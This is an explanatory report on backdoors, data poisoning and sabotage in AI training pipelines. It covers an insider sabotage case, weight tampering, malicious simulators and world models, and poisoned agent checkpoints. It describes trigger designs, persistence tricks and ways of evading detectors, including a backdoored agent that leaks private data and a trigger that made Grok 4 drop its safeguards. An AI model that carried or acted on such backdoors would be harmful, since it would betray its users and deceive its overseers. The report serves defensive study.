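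- Noise added to LlamaGen's training data ruined the results, but the data's overall statistics were adjusted to look normal.
- Altered code made some training updates too large while reporting normal values to the monitoring software.
- The order of the training data depended on the computer's clock, so engineers could not repeat a failed run exactly.
- Altered system files kept their original modification dates.
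- Tian attended the meetings at which engineers discussed what they had checked and what they would check next.

Goku's engineers spent more than two months looking for faults in the hardware, network and software. On 30 July, one of them found altered data-loading code on a single machine. According to the login records, only Tian and the machine's owners had used it. The next day, the team found more files in his personal directory.

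Everyone involved describes sabotage, and nobody has reported a hidden trigger in any of the models. Huxiu also describes a way of sending commands to machines through shared storage. Security engineers might call that a backdoor too, but it controls computers, not a model's behaviour. If the colleagues' account is accurate, the access would have been enough to plant a backdoor in a model, because a person who can replace the code that loads training data can also add examples containing a trigger.

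The comparison is worrying because sabotage causes visible failures. Goku's training kept crashing, so a team of engineers worked in shifts to find the cause, which still took them months. Nobody would have started looking for a successful backdoor, because it leaves ordinary performance intact.

A Beijing court has since treated a similar act as a crime. ITHome's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) reports that an engineer surnamed Wang received five years and ten months in prison in the city's first criminal case over damage to an AI model. The court also ordered Wang to pay the employer about 204,000 yuan. Such sentences may deter employees, but only if the employer can discover what happened.

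### What a valid signature proves

Companies often sign the software they build. The build system, which turns source code into a finished package, calculates a hash of the package, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file. It then records which source code and build system produced the package, and signs this record, called provenance, with a cryptographic key. Anyone who downloads the package can check that it matches the hash and that the signature is genuine. SLSA is a widely used standard for provenance, and a carmaker could apply the same idea to the weights of a driving policy.

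A valid SLSA signature proves where a file was made, but it doesn't rule out that an intruder had access to the build system. The Miasma worm, which struck in June 2026, is a self-spreading program that steals passwords and access keys from software developers. According to the security company NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*, its operators hijacked the credentials that an automated build system used to publish software, and released malicious versions of 32 packages under a Red Hat name. The packages carried valid SLSA signatures because they had come through the official publishing process.

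A few days later, the worm reached Microsoft's software repositories on GitHub, and GitHub disabled 73 of them within two minutes. The attackers had used a real contributor's account, whose credentials had already been used in an attack 17 days earlier. They backdated the malicious change to 2020 and marked it so that automatic checks would skip it. Just opening the project in certain programming tools, including AI coding assistants, could start the program that stole more credentials.

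NSFOCUS describes credential theft and does not report any altered models. But the worm collected keys for cloud services and remote logins, and many companies train and store models on machines that such keys unlock. It also spread through software libraries, so if a training team installed an infected library, the attackers could enter the pipeline without targeting that team.

For a driving policy, a signed record would list the training data, code and machines that produced the weights. It would reveal if someone swapped the file later, and it would help investigators identify which policies came from a machine they have since found to be compromised. It would not expose SleeperNets, which plants the backdoor during training, so the company would unknowingly sign the backdoored weights.

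### Secrecy and integrity

AI policy researcher Dave Banerjee argues that AI companies have concentrated on keeping their models secret and neglected the models' integrity, meaning freedom from unauthorised changes. He says a RAND report on securing model weights made a strong case for secrecy, but no equivalent exists for integrity. The two need different protections, because controls that stop people from copying the weights don't stop an engineer inside the company from editing the training data.

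Banerjee divides attacks on integrity into sabotage, which makes a model worse, and subversion, which makes it serve someone else. The ByteDance case is sabotage, and SleeperNets is subversion. He expects performance tests to catch sabotage more easily than subversion. He also points out that in subversion, a rare trigger is harder to find but limits the attacker's reach, because a backdoor that responds to an obscure phrase works only where the attacker can put that phrase.

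Banerjee's closest real example happened by accident. Grok 4 is a chatbot trained on posts from the social network X, where a security researcher known as Pliny had posted many instructions for defeating chatbots' safeguards. There were so many that Grok 4 learned to drop its safeguards when a user typed "!Pliny". Banerjee says there is no evidence that anyone planned this. Researchers have not yet reported a deliberate hidden trigger in a model in real use, though a good backdoor would be hard to notice.

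Banerjee considers protecting the training data the most important measure. If a company could be certain that nobody had altered its stored data, it could run all of it through the finished model and watch for misbehaviour. Any poisoned example would contain the trigger, so the company would find both the backdoor and its trigger. He acknowledges that this would be expensive, and that the company might have to know what kind of misbehaviour to look for.

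The proposal is harder to apply to reinforcement learning, because the policy generates much of its data during training and many developers discard it afterwards. A company would have to keep the episodes that the training algorithm used. The simulator's own recordings would contain no triggers, because SleeperNets adds them later. Keeping both sets would be better still, because comparing them would reveal every edited step.

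### Changing the weights after training

An intruder who arrives after training can tamper with the stored weights directly. Japan AISI's *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems*, a government institute's catalogue, lists this separately from poisoning the data or the model during training. Banerjee regards it as a lower priority. He expects crude changes, such as adding random noise to the weights, to make the model perform noticeably worse than the checkpoints that developers save during training. He also suspects that developers in a hurry may not make the comparison.

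More careful changes can leave performance almost unaffected. In *FlipVLA*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) put backdoors into two vision-language-action models for robots by changing just 68 bits, the ones and zeros that store the weights. Their attacker can't touch the training data or train the model further, but can study a copy of the model, change a few stored values and place an object where the robot will see it. Across four sets of simulated tasks, the attack succeeded at least 90% of the time when the object was present. When the object was absent, the robots' success rate fell by at most 1.5 percentage points, too little for most routine tests to detect.

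The backdoors could impair the robot even without the trigger. In one set of tests, the robot failed every time the trigger, a red mug, was in view, but it also did worse near an orange mug, completing between 65% and 83% of its tasks. An owner might notice the drop near the orange mug, though it would look like an ordinary weakness in the robot's vision.

A hash check would reveal the change, because altering even one bit of a file produces a different hash. Banerjee recommends regularly checking deployed weights against a reference. The company must calculate that reference before the intruder arrives and store it where the intruder can't replace it. Zhao and colleagues were also motivated by hardware attacks that flip bits in a computer's memory while it is running. Checking the file on disk would miss those, so the company would have to check the copy in memory too.

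If the tampering took place after training, the company can restore an earlier checkpoint, which a buyer who received only the altered file could not do.

### What the organisation has that a buyer lacks

An organisation with its own pipeline can examine how the policy came to behave as it does, which a buyer usually can't do. Each advantage this gives the organisation depends on some record or machine that the intruder has not reached.

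| What the organisation has | What it can do | When an intruder removes the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator recordings and training data | Compare what the simulator produced with what the training algorithm received | The intruder can edit both copies, or tampers inside the simulator |
| The reward code | Recalculate rewards and look for false ones | The intruder has changed the reward code, or the network that supplies rewards |
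| The training code and its libraries | Compare installed files with trusted originals | The trusted copy comes from the same compromised source |
| Login and change records | Find out who altered a machine | The intruder uses a colleague's account or can edit the records |
| Saved checkpoints | Find when the behaviour began and return to an earlier version | The compromise came before the first checkpoint |
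| The means to retrain | Start again without the backdoor | The corrupted data, library or employee is still there |

A SleeperNets intruder who controls only the training machine would leave the simulator untouched, so the company would still have the clean environment that a buyer struggles to find. The company could also recalculate the rewards on another machine, the same check that would expose TrojDRL. But if it keeps its simulator, logs and training code on one machine, under one set of passwords, the same intruder would control all of them.

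An insider is harder to guard against than an outsider who has stolen one password, because insiders know which checks their colleagues make. In the former colleagues' account of the ByteDance case, the monitoring readings were false, failed runs could not be repeated and the dates on altered files looked normal. The login records and a close look at the installed code still exposed the culprit. Engineers could have found the altered code much sooner by comparing the hash of every installed file with that of the official version, since an altered file has a different hash even if its date has been restored.

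Retraining is the most powerful of these advantages and the most expensive, and it has to wait until the company knows how the intruder got in. The colleagues say ByteDance engineers repeatedly restarted Goku's training while the person they suspect was still on the team.

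## A third-party opponent or world model used in honest training

Policies learn from experience, and companies often download part of what produces that experience, such as an opponent to practise against or a world model to practise in. An attacker who supplies one of these components can influence what the policy learns, even if the company keeps intruders off its training machines.

### A practice opponent that loses on purpose

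*Fox in the Henhouse* (ICML 2026) describes the Supply-Chain Backdoor attack, in which the victim downloads a ready-made opponent and trains its own policy against it. The opponent has the same access as an honest one. It receives its own view of the game and makes legal moves, but it can't read or change the victim's observations, rewards or weights.

The malicious opponent contains two policies, one that plays to win and one that loses as quickly as possible. It switches between them as follows:

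1. Most of the time, it plays to win.
2. Now and then it gives a signal, which is the trigger. In the main experiments, the signal is to do nothing for four time steps.
3. It works out the victim's next moves from changes on the screen. A small network does this with more than 99.5% accuracy.
4. If the victim makes the response that the attacker wants, the opponent loses on purpose until the victim has gained a set amount of reward. Otherwise, it goes back to playing to win.

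In Pong, the opponent loses on purpose by avoiding the ball. In Boxing, it stops punching and moves its head into the victim's fist. The victim's own reward code scores these points correctly, so the training algorithm reinforces the victim's response to the signal. Any later opponent who knows the signal can use the backdoor.

The equivalent for a carmaker might be a downloaded program that controls the other cars in a traffic simulator. One of those cars could brake in an odd rhythm and then give way whenever the learner pulled out in front of it. The learner would find that pulling out after that rhythm is safe. A real driver could later brake in the same rhythm without giving way.

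In the paper's main results, corrupting 3% of the data gives a peak success rate above 90% and cuts the victim's returns by more than 80%. Both results depend heavily on the game and the network. The table shows victims trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and its returns are for networks with memory.

| Game | Success, no memory | Success, with memory | Return, no trigger | Return, trigger in 10% of steps | Return, trigger in 30% of steps |
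|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 34.4% | 48.0% | 14.1 | 7.5 | 3.7 |
| Boxing | 35.0% | 91.3% | 82.6 | 67.9 | 13.1 |
| Surround | 67.3% | 83.2% | 9.0 | 4.5 | 0.7 |

The researchers think memory helps because the victim has to connect its response with rewards that come later. To cause the 80% cut, the opponent has to give the signal for almost a third of the game, which a person watching would probably notice. With the signal in 10% of steps, the Boxing victim lost only 18% of its return.

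The 3% figure also understates how much the opponent tampers with training. In the published algorithm, 3% is the chance at each ordinary step that the opponent begins the four-step signal. This means about one signal for every 33 ordinary steps, so the opponent would spend at least about a tenth of its time signalling or losing on purpose.

The researchers argue that a defender would struggle to see the attack in the training statistics. But in Pong, the network without memory scored 15.3 in normal play after the 3% attack, compared with 18.9 after honest training, so a company with an honest run for comparison might well notice. An attacker could avoid this by signalling less often. At 1%, the victim scored 18.8 and the signal still worked 33% of the time.

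The attack also succeeded about 40% of the time in a four-player version of Pong. It did about as well when the malicious player was the victim's teammate and punished it for not responding. In Simple Push, a game with continuous actions, it succeeded 78% of the time, but the victim's ordinary performance became much worse.

### Defences against a malicious opponent

The researchers tested only one defence, fine-tuning the victim against normal players. After 128,000 extra steps in Surround, the attack's success rate had fallen only from 83.2% to 69.5%. Training against a variety of opponents from the start didn't prevent the attack either.

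A search like PolicyCleanse might miss this backdoor because it looks for a policy that keeps failing after its opponent has stopped moving. The backdoor's response lasts only four steps.

Inspecting the download could be more useful. The opponent needs ordinary program code to track its rewards and switch between its policies, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation. A company that accepted only network weights would exclude the version they tested. It might not exclude a more careful one, because Wang and colleagues had already trained a single network to switch from winning to losing without such code.

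### Altered footage that misleads an honest world model

Robot developers are starting to use world models because real demonstrations are slow and expensive to collect. A developer can buy some footage of people operating robots by remote control and use a world model to generate many more examples from it.

*Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (Rathbun, Agha and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who sells video footage for training robots. The attacker changes only the colours in the frames, within set limits. The footage shows safe behaviour, and a policy trained directly on it would be safe, but the changes cause harm when the buyer feeds the frames into a world model. To calculate the changes, the attacker needs a copy of that world model. This is plausible because few companies can afford to train their own instead of using a public one. Training Cosmos-Predict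 2.5, a public world model, took 4,096 high-end graphics processors.

Cosmos-Predict 2.5 can generate a video from a starting image and a written instruction. The researchers tried to make it show a robot arm doing something dangerous when the instruction was safe, such as putting a bomb in a gift box when the user had asked for a toy train. They tested nine objects, with 20 videos for each object and setting. The success rate for single objects ranged from 0% to 100%. The averages across the nine objects are:

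| | Vague instruction | Specific instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly unfamiliar camera angle | 42% | 26% |
| Familiar camera angle | 15% | 4% |

With unaltered images, the average was about 1%. The buyer can write specific instructions, but the attacker records the footage and can choose an awkward camera angle. In many of the successful attacks, the dangerous object changed into the one the user had asked for. For example, a knife became a block of cheese, so a reviewer watching the generated video might think the robot had followed the instruction.

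The researchers couldn't use these videos to train a backdoored robot, because the software that infers a robot's movements from generated video was too unreliable in the new scenes.

They did complete the whole chain with a smaller world model, DINO-WM, which predicts the next state after each action. They added a trigger object to 5% of the starting images. From those images, the world model made sensible predictions if the policy took the attacker's target action and nonsensical ones otherwise. This makes every other action a bad choice, much as the malicious simulator in Daze does. The resulting policies did their simple navigation task as well as clean ones, but ran into a corner when the trigger appeared. Another world model, r2Dreamer, was much harder to manipulate, and they had to alter 25% of the starting images and change their method.

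The safety filter supplied with Cosmos-Predict 2.5 did not detect the altered images. It also failed to block plain requests to pick up a handgun, so it was probably never meant to catch such attacks. Rathbun and colleagues suggest training world models on attacked images to make them more robust, but did not test this. They note that their colour changes were fairly large, so careful inspection of the footage might catch some of them.

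### A delivery rider missing from the forecast

*BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) applies a related idea to driving. It targets a system in which a world model, VaViM, predicts the next few video frames from the car's front camera, and an action module, VaVAM, uses the world model's internal description of the future to plan the car's path. The attacker can add a small share of altered clips to the footage used to fine-tune the world model, but can't tamper with the action module or its training data.

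Each clip has eight frames. The attacker inserts an oncoming delivery rider in yellow into the first four and leaves the last four unchanged. The world model learns to predict that this rider will soon disappear, and the action module then plans for a clear road.

| Share of clips altered | Rider missing from the forecast | Car plans to drive on | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
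| 2.5% | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% |
| 5% | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |

The 5% setting required only 1,500 edited images. On ordinary footage, the backdoored models scored slightly better than the clean one on video quality and planned paths, so a developer running routine tests would see no reason for concern.

Shuai and colleagues used only one open-source system and compared planned paths with recorded drives, so they didn't measure collisions. Their data audit lists only 28 triggered validation clips for the 5% setting, which suggests that the percentages come from a small test.

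Similar objects sometimes triggered the backdoor too. The full failure occurred 24.6% of the time with a rider in blue and 31.4% with a yellow bicycle. A developer who tested the car's response to many kinds of cyclist might notice this. The trigger could also be a poor choice in a city where delivery riders often wear yellow, because test drivers would soon meet one and expose the backdoor, perhaps through a crash.

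Shuai and colleagues tested no defences. An obvious check is to look for objects that vanish between consecutive frames of the training footage. If a rider is near the car in the fourth frame and absent from the fifth, the clip is discontinuous even though each frame looks natural. The check would have to allow for real riders disappearing behind lorries.

### A compromised world model and a fresh controller

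In *When the World Lies* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026), the attacker publishes a pre-trained world model, then loses access to it and has no part in the victim's training. The victim uses only clean data, chooses the task and the rewards, and never encounters the trigger before deployment. The victim may train a new policy on futures that the world model predicts, or use a planner, which compares possible actions by predicting their results each time it has to act.

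The backdoored world model maps any image containing the trigger to roughly the same internal state, which also occurs in normal use. From that state, it predicts good results for the attacker's target action and bad results for every other action. The victim's own training or planning therefore selects the target action, although the attacker never specified a rule linking it to the trigger.

The table shows average scores for the trained policies and success rates for the planners, all in simulation.

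| Task | Controller | Clean world model, no trigger | Compromised, no trigger | Compromised, trigger shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker walk | Trained policy | 958 | 961 | 42 |
| Cheetah run | Trained policy | 874 | 861 | 1 |
| Quadruped walk | Trained policy | 697 | 519 | 209 |
| Walker run | Trained policy | 491 | 445 | 40 |
| Reacher | Planner | 81% | 78% | 11% |
| PushT | Planner | 90% | 82% | 1% |
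| TwoRoom | Planner | 88% | 87% | 29% |
| Cube | Planner | 72% | 67% | 25% |

In Walker walk and Cheetah run, the attacker controlled all six of the body's joints. The same trigger made almost no difference to policies built on clean world models. However, it lowered the Reacher planner's success rate from 81% to 52% even with a clean world model, so part of the fall in that row is not due to the backdoor.

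In the Walker run experiment, Riaño and colleagues tested whether the attacker has to know the victim's task. They built the backdoor for a walking body, and the victim then trained the same body to run. Only four of the six joints followed the attacker's target, but the runner still failed. The attacker does need to know whether the victim will train a policy or use a planner, because each requires a different version of the attack.

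A victim who checks the download may find nothing wrong. Three of four compromised world models were within the normal range of seven clean ones on every measure of prediction quality. The fourth stood out, but an attacker could run the same checks and publish only a model that passed. The large loss of ordinary performance in Quadruped walk would be harder to hide.

### Attempts to repair the world model

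Riaño and colleagues tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning the world model on clean data. In Walker walk, the fine-tuned model gave a score of 946 without the trigger and 24 with it, so the backdoor was as harmful as before. Much more aggressive fine-tuning removed the backdoor but lowered the score without the trigger to about 650. The same fine-tuning lowered a clean world model's score from about 957 to 156. A company that doesn't know the trigger also can't tell when it has fine-tuned enough.

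Fine-tuning and two related repairs reduced the share of triggered steps in which the Reacher planner closely matched the attacker's target from 95% to between 27% and 39%. The attacker could no longer control the planner precisely but could still make it fail, as the planner completed no more than 8% of its tasks when the trigger was present.

Riaño and colleagues also tested detectors that run during use. One, STRIP, blends each camera image with several clean images and checks whether the planner's response stays suspiciously constant. It separated triggered images from clean ones perfectly when the trigger was a red patch, but much less well when it was faint noise (an AUC of 0.72). A version that needs less computation and examines the world model's internal state detected both triggers. When they changed the attack to evade this version, the detector's AUC fell to 0.49, no better than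 guessing, and the trigger still hijacked 96% of episodes.

Even with a perfect detector, a moving car would need a safe fallback that doesn't depend on the suspect world model. An email filter can refuse to process a suspicious message, but a car has to do something at every step.

### An object instead of an edited image

Most of the triggers in *When the World Lies* are digital changes to the camera image, which few attackers could make in a real car. *TrojanWorld* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a magenta sphere that appears in the simulated scene and is captured by the system's ordinary camera. The compromised systems kept at least 98.8% of their clean performance. The triggered behaviour could continue after the sphere had gone, whereas in the attack by Riaño and colleagues it stopped almost immediately.

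In exchange, the attacker needs to know more. Huang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the exact module that will choose the actions. They also assume that nobody changes the module after release. These assumptions fit a buyer who downloads a complete system better than one who trains a new controller. Huang and colleagues adapted three existing defences, and none fully removed the backdoor while preserving normal performance.

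### What secure training machines leave open

Checks designed to catch an intruder on the training machines would miss these attacks. To detect SleeperNets, a company could compare the simulator's recordings with the data the training algorithm received. With a malicious opponent, the two would match because the opponent actually made those moves, and recalculating the rewards would find no errors.

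Bringing one component in-house helps only if the attacker was supplying that component. A company that trained its own world model from scratch would be safe from the checkpoint that Riaño and colleagues describe, but it would still be exposed to BadDreamer if it used outside footage. Keeping the world model private would make the attack through altered footage harder, because that attacker needs a copy of the model to calculate the alterations.

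A malicious supplier doesn't have to target a particular company and could instead publish one component and wait to see who builds on it. In Daze, Rathbun and colleagues designed their malicious simulator to work without knowledge of the user's task, because developers use the same simulator for many different robots. A compromised world model can likewise affect victims with different goals.

A carmaker's security review should therefore cover the programs that control other cars in its simulator, the starting weights of its world model and the sources of its footage. For each one, the carmaker could keep an alternative from an unrelated supplier. If it later found a component to be malicious, it could retrain with the alternative.

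## A pre-trained checkpoint that the buyer trains further

Many companies start from somebody else's checkpoint and train it further on their own data. NVIDIA expects developers to do this with its Alpamayo driving models. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built its software agent Composer 2 by further training Kimi K2.5, another company's model. They cite this as an example of the practice, not of an attack.

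The provider and the buyer are each responsible for part of the training. The buyer knows its own data and rewards but not the provider's. It often trains the model in two stages, first with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate recorded examples of good work, and then with reinforcement learning. A buyer who keeps both stages clean might hope they will overwrite any backdoor in the checkpoint.

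### Three ways into a software agent

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested three ways to plant a backdoor in a software agent, a language model that does tasks by calling tools or browsing websites. The attacker can poison the developer's training records, supply a base model that already has a backdoor, or tamper with the environment where the developer collects those records.

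The experiments used simulated tasks from τ-Bench, where the agent handles customer service for a shop or an airline, and WebArena, where it carries out tasks on websites. When the trigger appears, the backdoored agent sends private information to the attacker's server and then usually carries on with its task. The table shows how often this happened in triggered tasks.

| Entry point | What the attacker supplies | Success in τ-Bench | Success in WebArena |
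|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | Some of the training records | 97.1% with 100 poisoned records | 99.1% with 454 poisoned records |
| Backdoored base model | The checkpoint, which the developer then trains on clean data | Above 90% | 100% |
| Poisoned environment | A tool or web page used while collecting records | 100% with 200 poisoned records | 91.7% with 1,242 poisoned records |

The poisoned-data attack had a sharp threshold. In τ-Bench, where the developer had about 4,000 clean records, 40 poisoned records had no effect and 80 worked about 1% of the time, but 100 worked almost every time. Success also depended on the trigger's wording. With 5% of the web records poisoned, a trigger in ordinary language worked 98.2% of the time, while a random-looking string of the same length worked only 8.4% of the time. A defender who searches the data for gibberish is therefore looking for the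 less effective of these two kinds of trigger.

To save money, developers often record a large "teacher" model as it works on websites or with tools, then train a cheaper "student" model to imitate it. In a poisoned environment, an attacker who controls one of the websites can corrupt the training data without direct access to it, by hiding instructions in a page where the teacher will read them but people won't see them. If the teacher follows the instructions, the record pairs the hidden text with the malicious action, and the student learns to take that action when it encounters the text.

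Models can obey hidden instructions without any poisoned training, so Boisvert and colleagues checked how much the training added. After it, the rate at which the student obeyed the same instructions rose from 17% to 100% in τ-Bench and from 41% to 92% in WebArena.

The developer would see nothing wrong in the results. Training on the records from the poisoned environment raised the agent's success at ordinary τ-Bench tasks from 23% to 44%, because most of the records were good examples.

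### Defences against the three attacks

Boisvert and colleagues screened the training data with four guardrail models, which are language models trained to flag harmful content. None caught more than 8% of the directly poisoned records. The one that caught the most also flagged 52% of the clean τ-Bench records, because customer service involves addresses and card numbers.

Screening worked better against the poisoned web environment. One guardrail model, AprielGuard, flagged 69% of the poisoned records and none of the clean ones. Boisvert and colleagues argue that the 370 or so it missed would still be enough, since 225 had produced some successful attacks in the poisoned-data tests. But 225 was the smallest number that had any effect, so the attack might have been much weaker after screening. In τ-Bench, the best guardrail model would have left 158 poisoned records, well above the 100 with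 which the attack almost always worked.

Two guardrail models that monitored the agent while it worked also failed to stop the environment attack, which still succeeded every time in τ-Bench and at least 85% of the time in WebArena.

Boisvert and colleagues tested Watch the Weights on the backdoored base model. This method checks for unusual activity along the directions in which fine-tuning has changed the weights. It flagged every triggered task, but also 97% of harmless tasks in τ-Bench and all of them in WebArena. They blame the data that defined normal activity. For τ-Bench, this data was mostly general examples of tool use, so ordinary airline tasks looked abnormal. A buyer with more representative examples might get fewer false alarms.

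### Whether clean fine-tuning removes the backdoor

The trigger never appears in clean data, so fine-tuning on that data can disturb a backdoor only as a side effect of changing the weights for other reasons.

Hubinger and colleagues showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that further training may not remove a backdoor. They trained language models to write code with security flaws when a trigger appeared. The backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning for safety, and adversarial training, which uses inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour.

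Boisvert and colleagues found the same in agents. In the WebArena test, the buyer had an unusually good dataset, a clean version of the one the attacker had poisoned, and the attack still worked every time. In τ-Bench, the buyer trained on up to 5,000 clean examples, but only 70 were airline tasks and none came from the shop where the attacker had planted the backdoor. The base models' poisoning rates were also high, at 50% in τ-Bench and 25% in WebArena. An attacker who trains the base model can choose such rates, but a backdoor that entered through a few bad records might be easier to remove.

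The results of Zhan and colleagues are more encouraging for the buyer. They planted backdoors in three models that fix software bugs. A trigger comment in the code made the agent send a file of passwords and keys to the attacker. Before any clean training, the attack worked in all 100 tests on each model. After 3,000 rounds of supervised fine-tuning on clean examples, it worked 8% of the time in the smallest model, 20% in the middle one and 7% in the largest. The two studies used different tasks and training data, so it is hard to say why fine-tuning helped so much more here.

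Zhan and colleagues explain the erosion by considering a single step of clean training. Let L_b be the model's error on the attacker's triggered examples, so a low value means a strong backdoor. Training on clean data moves the weights θ a small distance η against g_c, the gradient of the error on the buyer's examples. To a first approximation, the backdoor's error becomes

$$L_b(\theta - \eta g_c) \approx L_b(\theta) - \eta \, g_b \cdot g_c$$

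where g_b is the gradient of L_b. If the two gradients point in opposite directions, their product is negative, and each step of clean training weakens the backdoor. If they are at right angles, clean training leaves it alone. An attacker can therefore make a backdoor last longer by starting with a very low L_b, or by arranging the weights so that the buyer's training doesn't pull against the backdoor.

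In the PersistBD attack, the attacker does both before releasing the model. The attacker needs to know what kind of task the buyer has in mind and which agent software the buyer will use, but doesn't need the buyer's data. PersistBD raised the attack success rate after clean fine-tuning from 20% to 74% in the middle-sized model and from 7% to 37% in the largest.

The largest model would have been hard to sell, though. It solved 33.7% of a set of test problems before the attack, and the backdoored versions solved less than 7%. The buyer's training didn't restore the lost ability. A buyer who could compare the checkpoint with the original model would have noticed the drop at once. The smaller models solved few or no problems even before the attack, so their scores had little room to fall.

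### Hiding where fine-tuning barely reaches

In a robot policy, an attacker has a simpler way to make a backdoor last, which is to put it in the parts that fine-tuning changes least. A vision-language-action model has large networks that process images and language, and smaller parts that handle the particular robot, such as the action head, which turns the model's internal values into movements. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Inject Once Survive Later* that fine-tuning changed the image and language networks 100 to 1,000 times less than it changed the action head and the part that reads the robot's own position.

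The INFUSE attack puts the backdoor only in the parts of the model that change least during fine-tuning. To find them, the attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model on several clean tasks and measures how far each part's weights move, how much those changes affect the model's errors, and how far the part's activations shift. The attacker then trains the most stable parts on demonstrations in which an everyday object acts as the trigger, and leaves the rest unchanged. The attacker does all this before the buyer downloads the model.

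Zhou and colleagues compared this with BadVLA, an earlier attack that doesn't choose where to put the backdoor. The table shows success rates after the buyer fine-tunes the model on clean data.

| Model | Test | BadVLA | INFUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-7B | Four sets of simulated tasks | 31.7% | 95.3% |
| π0.5 | The same simulated tasks | 45.2% | 85.9% |
| SpatialVLA-4B | A different simulator | 39.4% | 91.7% |
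| OpenVLA-7B | A physical robot arm | 36.6% | 79.8% |

Another experiment supports their explanation. When they put the backdoor in the parts of OpenVLA-7B that fine-tuning changes most, its success rate fell to 10.8%, compared with 42.2% when they spread it over the whole model.

"Success" here means that the robot fails at its task, not that it does something the attacker has chosen. The measure is

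$$\text{ASR} = \left(1 - \frac{\text{backdoored success with trigger}}{\text{clean success with trigger}}\right) \times \frac{\text{backdoored success without trigger}}{\text{clean success without trigger}}$$

with a maximum of 100%. On the physical arm, for example, a clean model knocked over the right object in 45% of attempts with the trigger in view and 46% without it. The backdoored model managed 8% and 44%. The attack success rate is therefore (1 − 8/45) × 44/46, or about 79%. An owner whose robot already failed more than half the time might take the triggered failures for more of the same. But these results don't show that an attacker could make the arm carry out a chosen movement after the buyer's fine-tuning.

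Zhou and colleagues tried compressing the camera images, adding noise to them, and resetting up to a fifth of the model's modules. The attack's success rate stayed above 87% in every case. They suggest that defenders could look for parts of the model that change unusually little during fine-tuning. This seems unlikely to work by itself, because those parts also change very little in a clean model, which is why the attacker chose them.

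A buyer could instead change the image and language networks more by training them harder, but this can damage them, and they hold most of what the buyer paid for. When Riaño and colleagues fine-tuned compromised world models, they removed the backdoor only by ruining ordinary performance.

### When reinforcement learning strengthens the backdoor

Reinforcement learning after the fine-tuning does not reliably remove a backdoor. When Boisvert and colleagues trained a backdoored agent on 200 clean shop tasks, its success at ordinary tasks rose from 35% to 45%, while the attack's success rate stayed between 99.6% and 99.7%. The reward depended only on whether the agent finished the task, and the trigger never appeared, so nothing in the training discouraged the leak.

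Zhan and colleagues also saw little change in most of their tests. In one test, which put the trigger near the start of the task, the attack's success rate rose from 6% to 12%. With only 100 attempts at each stage, the increase could be due to chance.

Lai and colleagues found a much larger increase with a backdoor that helps the model answer correctly. Their attacker poisons the supervised fine-tuning data so that the model occasionally sends a question to the attacker's server, which replies with the correct answer. Before reinforcement learning, the model does this at most 0.2% of the time, so a buyer who tests the checkpoint is unlikely to notice.

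The buyer then runs GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, on clean questions. For each question, the model makes several attempts, and GRPO compares the reward for each attempt, r_i, with the others in the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here A_i is the attempt's advantage, and std(r) measures how widely the rewards vary. Suppose the model tries a hard question four times. Three attempts made without help score 0, and one that queries the attacker's server scores 1. The average is 0.25, so the attempt that used the server scores 0.75 above average. GRPO therefore reinforces querying the server, even though the buyer's reward is correct.

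Lai and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial one. In a version without a trigger, Qwen didn't call the server at all during the first 144 training steps, but was calling it on nearly every training question by step 300. With a trigger, the results on new questions were:

| Model | Calls with trigger, before | Calls with trigger, after | Calls without trigger, after |
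|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | About 1% | About 30% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | About 0% | About 73% | About 7% |

At 7%, the Haiku backdoor would be easy to expose, because one ordinary question in 14 would send a request to an unknown server. The attack also failed when Lai and colleagues planted a weaker backdoor in Qwen, with 2% of the fine-tuning data poisoned. The minimum share of poisoned data the attack needs is unclear, since they say elsewhere that poisoned examples made up less than 1% of the data.

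The attacker needs a way to poison the model before reinforcement learning and a server that the model can reach throughout the buyer's training. Lai and colleagues consider this combination hard to obtain. The buyer must also allow outside network connections during training and use questions similar to those in the poisoned data. The trigger has to be common in the buyer's training questions, or GRPO would have nothing to reinforce. Attackers usually want a rare trigger, so they would have to find a phrase that is common in training sets but uncommon in use.

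Some damage can outlast the connection to the server. In one experiment, the server's replies taught Qwen to write insecure code. The share of insecure answers on new requests rose from 6% to 72%, without the model needing to call the server. A similar attempt to make Haiku recommend a brand failed because Haiku identified the instruction as advertising and refused to repeat it.

Ordinary safety tools missed most of the calls. Llama Guard, which looks for harmful content, flagged 13 of 409 training transcripts, but none of the 13 contained a call to the server. A general-purpose language model auditor flagged 22, and only one of those contained a call. Lai and colleagues think a reviewer looking specifically for unusual tool use would probably catch the calls. Blocking connections to unapproved addresses during training should stop the attack altogether.

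Reinforcement learning should therefore strengthen a backdoor that increases reward and weaken one that reduces it, provided the backdoor behaviour occurs during training. If a driving policy's backdoor responds to a sticker that never appears in the buyer's simulator, keeping the backdoor may not reduce the policy's reward in training.

### Coding agents that run the attacker's commands

Microsoft security researchers warn in *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code on the user's machine. Three of them also worked with researchers at Northeastern University on a more detailed study, *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026).

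The attacker in *Kerkoporta* fine-tunes an open-weight model, publishes it as an improved version and then has no control over it. The trigger can be anywhere in what the agent reads, such as the output of a tool. The agent responds to the trigger with a properly formatted command, which the surrounding software runs like any other. The command can steal data, or alter or delete files. A software agent's trigger is easier to deliver than a sticker on a road sign, because the attacker only has to put it in something the agent will read.

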